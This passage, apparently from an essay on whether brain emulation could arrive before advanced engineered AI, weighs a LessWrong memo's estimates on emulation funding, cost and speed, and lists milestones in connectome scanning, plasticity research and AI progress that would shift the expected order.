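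Such a halt might not last. Suppose it has the same chance of collapsing every month and lasts 12 months on average. The chance that it survives the 12 months needed to build an emulation is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The LessWrong memo calculates that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would save about 0.3 months, which would raise that chance by less than one percentage point. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if they are, a 10% chance that politics would allow a halt, so a 1% chance of both. These figures are guesses, but the plan would need several things to go right.

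Eth thinks emulations would be useful because copies of careful, ethical people could help design more powerful AI safely. The argument relies partly on Hanson's estimate that emulated people might think 1,000 times faster than biological ones, but on the hardware described earlier they would run at most a few times faster. The memo estimates that an hour of an emulated person's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's.

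More money for emulation could make a bigger difference. The memo puts current spending in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, with fewer than 500 people in the field, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions. The first human wiring map might cost about as much as a few months of AI investment. According to the memo, spending on that scale would meaningfully shift the dates but is unlikely before AGI. New laboratories take years to build and staff, so even a sudden large increase in funding would probably do little if AGI is less than five years away.

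### What would change the order

For copying to move ahead, emulation would have to go well and engineered AI would have to slow down. Progress on emulation is easier to check. Schons's forecast implies that by about 2034 a fly or zebrafish model will predict behaviour it wasn't fitted to. A model that also learned from experience would be much stronger evidence of progress. The US National Institutes of Health plans to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring map by 2033. A complete map several years before 2033, or a microscope with both the speed and the detail a human scan needs, would suggest that scanning is no longer a serious obstacle.

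The most important discovery would be that a few simple plasticity rules cover most types of neuron. According to the LessWrong memo, a million measurements might then be enough. If the rules depend heavily on context, researchers might need 100 million measurements or more, and emulation could come well after Schons's dates.

Engineered AI is still bad at tasks such as choosing research directions and learning permanently from experience. If several years of heavy investment brought little improvement in these areas, Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts would fail, and Koene's argument would become much stronger. A slowdown in mathematics or coding alone would be weaker evidence, because AI is already very good at both.

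In Sandberg's scenarios, if computing is the last requirement to be met, researchers can emulate small animals long before they can emulate a human, which gives plenty of warning. If neuroscience is the last requirement, the field can seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, with enough computing power already available to run many copies. Computing is no longer clearly the main obstacle, so a lack of visible progress is weaker evidence against emulation than it would have been in 2014.
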